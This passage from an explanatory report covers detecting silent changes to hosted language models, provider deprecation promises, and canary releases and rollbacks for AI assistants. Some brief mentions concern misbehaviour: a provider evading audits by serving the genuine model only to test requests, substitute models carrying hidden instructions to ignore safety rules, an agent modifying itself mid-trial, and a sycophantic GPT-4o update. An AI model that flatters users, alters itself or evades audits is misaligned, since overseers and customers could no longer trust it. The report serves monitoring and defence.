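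It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The company hosting such a model can change its software or substitute a compressed copy, even though customers might expect these models to be the most stable.

The difference between 34 and 3 is partly due to the choice of endpoints. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had only a fifth of the endpoints, and all three of the remaining changes. They had about 0.3 suspected changes per endpoint per year, compared with about 1.1 at the other seven providers. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change. This is compatible with the many fingerprints that Ristea and Mavroudis found, because they collected them in different months and a change of server may barely affect the probabilities.

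The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

An alarm doesn't show what caused a change or whether it matters. In one case, the tokens on the list changed but their probabilities didn't, which probably reflects a superficial change in how the host converted the model's output into text. The method can also miss changes that matter. For example, it could miss a provider making answers shorter at busy times, because the first token might stay the same.

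Many services also hide the probabilities. OpenRouter passes requests to many providers, and of the 710 endpoints that responded there, only 23% returned probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting one-token requests sent to GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though it still accepted them on its own API.

### Detecting a change from the words alone

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up that describes a method needing only the model's output. The method looks for prompts where two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. Because of rounding, repeated requests with these prompts give different answers even at temperature 0. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, and the model then returns the same first token every time.

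To find such prompts, the customer sends many very short inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The customer records 50 answers to each of five of these prompts, then checks for changes by sending each one three more times. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, all three new answers will match a quarter of the time by chance, so a match on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. All five prompts would produce three matching answers by chance only about once in 1,000 checks.

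On a set of altered models, the method scored 0.90 with hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year. The best alternative that also used only the output scored 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues also checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. The host Together AI had announced one of these changes in its public changelog. On 29 January 2026, it began redirecting requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model about twice the size. The researchers monitored only endpoints where they had found suitable prompts, so eight in 53 is not a general rate. The method fails if a provider hides a model's reasoning, because the customer can't see the first token.

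Dima and colleagues instead compared the vocabulary and style of large samples of generated text, such as invented product reviews. They showed that this method can distinguish one model from another, but a silent update may be a much smaller change than a switch between models.

### When a provider might conceal a substitution

A dishonest provider could easily recognise repeated requests containing only "x", send those to the genuine model and give ordinary customers a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by sending ordinary-looking questions, each only once.

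The customer needs a genuine copy of the model to run locally. For each of 100 questions, the customer gets one answer from the provider and 100 from the local copy, then uses the local copy to score how predictable the words in each answer are. The customer ranks the provider's answer by its score among the local answers to the same question. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly, with about ten of the provider's 100 answers in each tenth of the range. If 30 fall in the top tenth, the provider is probably not running the same model.

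Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that went to a substitute from none to all, and averaged the detection rate over that range. The test detected hidden instructions to ignore safety rules 86% to 90% of the time. It detected compressed copies that stored each weight in 4 bits 39% to 64% of the time, but detected 8-bit copies only 5% to 13% of the time. The test is designed to have a 5% false alarm rate, so the lowest result is no better than chance.

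Customers can't use this test on models such as Claude, because they can't download the weights. The researchers also didn't try it against a provider that knew exactly how it worked.

### What the main providers promise

Providers' published promises mostly concern when a model will be retired. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, while previews may get as little as two weeks. It can act faster for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and warns that requests to a retired model will fail. Microsoft, which hosts models for its own customers, stops accepting new customers for a model 12 months after launch and sets its retirement date for 18 months after launch. It can retire a model earlier in an emergency.

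OpenAI doesn't seem to have kept its promise of at least six months' notice. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, which is three months' notice. The promise was already on OpenAI's *Deprecations* page in August, and the shutdown notice doesn't mention safety or compliance. One complaint on OpenAI's developer forum is that the shutdown comes "without required notice".

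Even if a provider keeps its promise not to change a model, the servers, filters and settings behind the model's name may change before the provider retires it.

### What a customer can do

The shop should pin a dated version where the provider offers one. Otherwise the provider may change the model on its own schedule, as with the Google Cloud aliases that have automatically moved to the latest stable Gemini model. A pinned version will still be retired eventually, so the shop should start testing a replacement as soon as it hears of the retirement. Anthropic's 60 days' notice could be tight, since Fin once needed about two months to fix a single fault.

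The shop should also run a small regression suite regularly, even when it has changed nothing itself. If the provider returns log-probabilities, the shop can track them every hour and run the suite whenever they shift, but it still needs scheduled runs to catch changes that the tracking misses. The shop should keep its own copy of the suite, because providers retire testing tools too. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, where customers could store and run such tests, to shut down on 30 November 2026.

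The shop can also ask its provider for notice of retirements and of changes to serving software, filters and compression, and for a period when both versions are available. OpenAI says that some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that providers run models on secure hardware that signs each answer with proof of the exact configuration, so that customers can verify that nothing has changed. This would need the provider's cooperation and a lot of engineering work, so for now customers have to rely on promises and their own tests.

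## How is a faulty change contained and undone?

Some faults get through every test. A canary release limits how many customers they affect, and a rollback returns the product to its previous version.

### How a canary release works

Before a canary release starts, the team decides how much traffic the new version will get, how long to wait before increasing it, which results mean the trial should stop, and who or what will stop it.

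If a new prompt made 20% of the invented shop's answers fail, a full release would cause 4,000 of its 20,000 daily conversations to fail. A canary with 5% of the traffic would limit that to 200. But the error rate for the whole service would rise by only 1 percentage point, as Google's *Canarying Releases* shows with the same percentages. That increase can look like ordinary variation, so the team has to measure the canary and the old version separately.

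Commey suggests giving an edited prompt 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. Little evidence supports such figures, and *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* describes fixed waiting periods and rollback margins as "operational folklore". At a minimum, the trial must last long enough for a fault to appear. Performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a trial in quiet hours would miss them. The 2026 caching fault in Claude Code affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a 30-minute trial could not have revealed it.

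The shop might stop the trial at once if the assistant reveals another customer's address. It might also stop if, after 1,000 conversations, the new version's failure rate is at least five percentage points above the old one's. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists an abnormal mix of tool calls among its triggers. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, advises setting the criteria before the trial and giving someone explicit authority to stop it. Lonkar also warns against letting an agent modify itself during the trial, because the version being tried would no longer be the one that passed the earlier tests.

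Software can apply the rule automatically. Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, describe a Google system that evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day. It compares each canary with a control group and returns "pass" or "fail", and the release software then continues the release, rolls it back or alerts a person. The system learns from past releases which differences are normal for a product. This reduces false alarms, but if engineers keep retrying a dangerous change, the system eventually classifies its effects as normal.

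If the canary passes, the team increases its share of traffic in steps. Google recommends looking first for the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes, and adding subtler measures as the group grows. It strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping trials can contaminate each other's results. Airbnb expanded its redesigned support assistant by region and language, according to *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*. Before the expansion, an internal risk check blocked one version that had passed the checks for correctness and use of sources.

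Sending only a small share of traffic to the new version is weak protection when one conversation can include a large refund. Lonkar suggests also limiting which tools that version can use, how often it can call them and what data it can reach. The shop could require a person to approve every refund during the canary.

### What 1,000 clean sessions prove

Suppose the shop finds no dangerous safety advice in 1,000 canary sessions. If such advice occurs at a rate *p* and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives

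*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 sessions, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.3%. If the true rate were any higher, the shop would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no cases. But a rate of 0.3% would still mean 60 cases a day after full release.

If the shop's grader catches only half of the dangerous answers, the limit doubles to 0.6%. If a few customers account for most of the sessions, 1,000 sessions are weaker evidence than the formula suggests. A single confirmed case raises the limit from 0.3% to about 0.47%. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the shop would need 30,000 clean sessions, which a 5% canary would take a month to collect.

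### How a canary differs from an A/B test

Canarying and A/B testing both compare two versions over the same period, and Google calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process". But Davidovič and Beyer's system checks only whether the canary is "meaningfully worse", and can do so with five minutes of data. An A/B test estimates whether the new version is better and by how much, which takes more users and usually at least a week.

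Five minutes is enough for a busy web server that reports its own errors, but the shop's 5% canary would handle only three or four conversations in that time. After a day, graders could score 1,000 conversations from each version. If 10% of conversations normally fail, the standard error of the difference in failure rates would be about 1.3 percentage points, so the shop could detect a five-point rise but not a one-point rise. Passing the canary would rule out a large rise in failures, but the shop would still need an A/B test to find out whether shorter answers help.

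### What a rollback has to restore

Saving the old prompt is not enough for a rollback, because the assistant's behaviour also depends on other parts of the system. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) counts tools, permissions and approval policies as parts of an agent's version. Lonkar also includes routing, the format of stored memory and any steps for converting data back. The shop should store all of these with the prompt, the settings and the model's dated name under one release number. It can then restore them together, unless the model's maker has retired the old model.

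The team should also rehearse the rollback, because rollbacks can fail even in a system designed for them. In simulated robot tasks, Qin and colleagues found that rollback succeeded in 79.8% of cases where an upgrade's behaviour drifted after activation. The rate may be very different for a customer-service assistant.

Rollback is fastest when the old version is still running, since the team only has to redirect traffic. Google notes that running both versions takes twice the resources. By comparison, OpenAI needed about 24 hours to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025.

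Because a rollback undoes everything in a release, releasing one change at a time lets a team remove a faulty edit without losing good ones. Teams should also limit an edit to the model they wrote it for, as Anthropic now requires for Claude Code. The same words can help one model and harm another, as happened in Commey's experiment with generic rules. At Disney, Kim and colleagues save each version of a prompt so that they can restore it, and they retest prompts when the model changes.

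The previous version may be worse than older ones. If a team accepts a loss of up to one point in each release, the score could fall ten points over ten releases without any release failing its test. Lonkar therefore compares each new version with a fixed older one on important abilities, and treats replacing that older version as a change that needs its own test.

### What a rollback can't undo

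Restoring the old prompt doesn't recover a refund or withdraw a promise, so the shop has to find the affected customers and decide what to do for each. Restoring an agent can even repeat an action. *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that a restored agent words its requests slightly differently the second time, so an outside service may treat a repeated payment as a new one. Recording completed actions, the safeguard Jarmak describes for agents that crash and retry, helps prevent this. The survey found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory.

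Text that the faulty version saved can also remain after the rollback. Suppose the assistant wrote "this customer gets free return postage" in a customer's notes. The restored version will read the note and may repeat the promise. Deleting the note may not be enough, because the assistant may have copied the claim into a summary or a shared file. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that recovery has to include such derived material, though it acknowledges that the attacks it cites are a reason for this requirement and not proof of it.

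*ChronoMem* (2026) describes a way to return an agent's whole memory to an earlier state instead of restoring entries one by one. For the shop, this would remove the false promise and any copies of it in that memory, but it would also remove a new address the customer gave the same day. If the shop labels each saved note with the release that wrote it, staff can review the suspect notes and keep the rest.

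Users' habits don't return to normal immediately after a rollback either. Customers who learned to ask separately about postage may keep doing so, and workarounds that programmers wrote for the faulty version may cause trouble under the restored one. Quality may therefore still be below its earlier level if a team measures it the next day.

### When restoring one prompt makes things worse

Other components may also have been changed to fit the new version. In the shop's original pipeline, the rewriter turns each message into a plain search query, and the search tool searches all the help pages. The team then edits the prompt so that the rewriter adds a topic label, such as "returns", to the query, and changes the search tool to look only at pages with that label. If a query has no label, the tool searches the "general" pages.

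The new rewriter mislabels some messages that mention two orders, and the share of failed conversations rises from 10% to 12%. A developer traces the fault to the rewriter and restores its old prompt, but leaves the search tool as it is. Queries now have no labels, so every search covers only the general pages. Suppose those pages can answer 40% of questions, and that conversations still fail 10% of the time on those questions but now fail 80% of the time on the other 60%. The overall failure rate is then 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 80% = 52%.

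| Rewriter prompt | Search tool | Failed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 10% |
| New | New | 12% |
| Old | New | 52% |

The old prompt worked well with the old search tool, but nobody had tested it with the new one. The server would log no errors, because the search would still return pages at normal speed and the composer would still write fluent replies. Restoring both components would bring the failure rate back to 10%.

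The numbers are invented, but such mismatches do happen. Kim and colleagues describe a case at Disney in which a database of categories lost its contents and the system then misfiled everything, though its prompt had not changed. In 2025, a compiler fault at Anthropic appeared after engineers removed an old workaround that had been hiding it.

Using a fixed format for data passed between components makes it safer to roll back one component alone. Airbnb's assistant passes information between its planning and writing models in a fixed format that software checks, so operators can roll back only the part that failed. In the shop, a similar check could have rejected the first query that lacked a label. But Airbnb has to coordinate versions of the tool list, the prompts and the checking software.

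### Fast reversal or long trials

When the change is a fix, a gradual rollout leaves some users exposed to the fault for longer. Suppose a known fault affects 3% of the shop's conversations, or 600 a day. If the fix goes to 5% of conversations in a two-day canary and then to 50% in a seven-day A/B test, the fault will affect another 3,240 conversations before the full release (2 × 0.95 × 600 + 7 × 0.5 × 600).

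Now suppose the shop releases the fix to everyone at once, with a 10% chance that it causes a new fault in 10% of conversations. The expected harm is 200 conversations for each day the new fault lasts. If the team can detect and reverse the fault within a day, fast release does far less harm than the slower process. It keeps that advantage as long as detection takes less than about 16 days, even if the slower process would have caught the new fault immediately. Claude Code's caching fault lasted 15 days, and its lower effort setting lasted 34 days.

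Google's experience supports releasing changes and reversing faulty ones quickly. Its reliability engineers assume every new release may contain bugs, according to *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017). If testing can't find them all, it makes sense to release small changes often, because each is easier to reverse and fixes reach users sooner. The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, according to *Canary analysis* (Davidovich and Chamley). But this experience comes from ordinary software, where many faults produce errors within minutes, while a language model may give slightly worse advice without producing any errors.

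Long trials are better for harms that build up slowly or cannot be reversed, but strict approval rules also reject good changes. Lonkar simulated a process that approves a change only when there is strong evidence of a benefit, after correcting for a grader's bias. With 5,000 samples per measure, it rejected between 24% and 47% of the real improvements, depending on the bias. With 20,000 samples, it accepted nearly all of them. It never accepted a harmful change in 3,000 simulated series of ten candidates. A process without the correction, using a strongly biased grader, accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of the series. The simulation involved no real agents, but it suggests that checking the grader is worth the extra samples.

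People are also tempted to skip a slow process in an emergency, and a rushed prompt edit can add a second fault to the first. If the old version is safe, the team should roll back first and then test the fix at normal speed. If the old version isn't safe, a short emergency procedure is better than none. The shop could replay the failed conversations, run a small regression suite and try the fix on 1% of traffic for an hour, then complete the usual tests after the release.

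The shop can quickly release a change to the tone of its delivery answers, because the change is easy to reverse and unlikely to do lasting harm. An edit that lets the assistant approve larger refunds should get a longer trial with restricted permissions. Lonkar recommends assigning these risk levels before testing, so that the team isn't tempted to relax the rules after a good early result.

### What the law requires

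Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime. Providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance, in proportion to its risks, and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements.

Those requirements do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment of 8 July 2026, which took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). An assistant that answers questions about parcels is unlikely to count as high-risk.

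In medicine, a change to a prompt or model can also require a regulator's involvement. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* warns that a significant shift in behaviour may require a new assessment or notice to the regulator. In the United States, a 2022 law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device, so that the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each. Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, a plan for AI software should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. An edit outside the plan may still need a new application, so a manufacturer can't rely on the plan for an unforeseen emergency fix.
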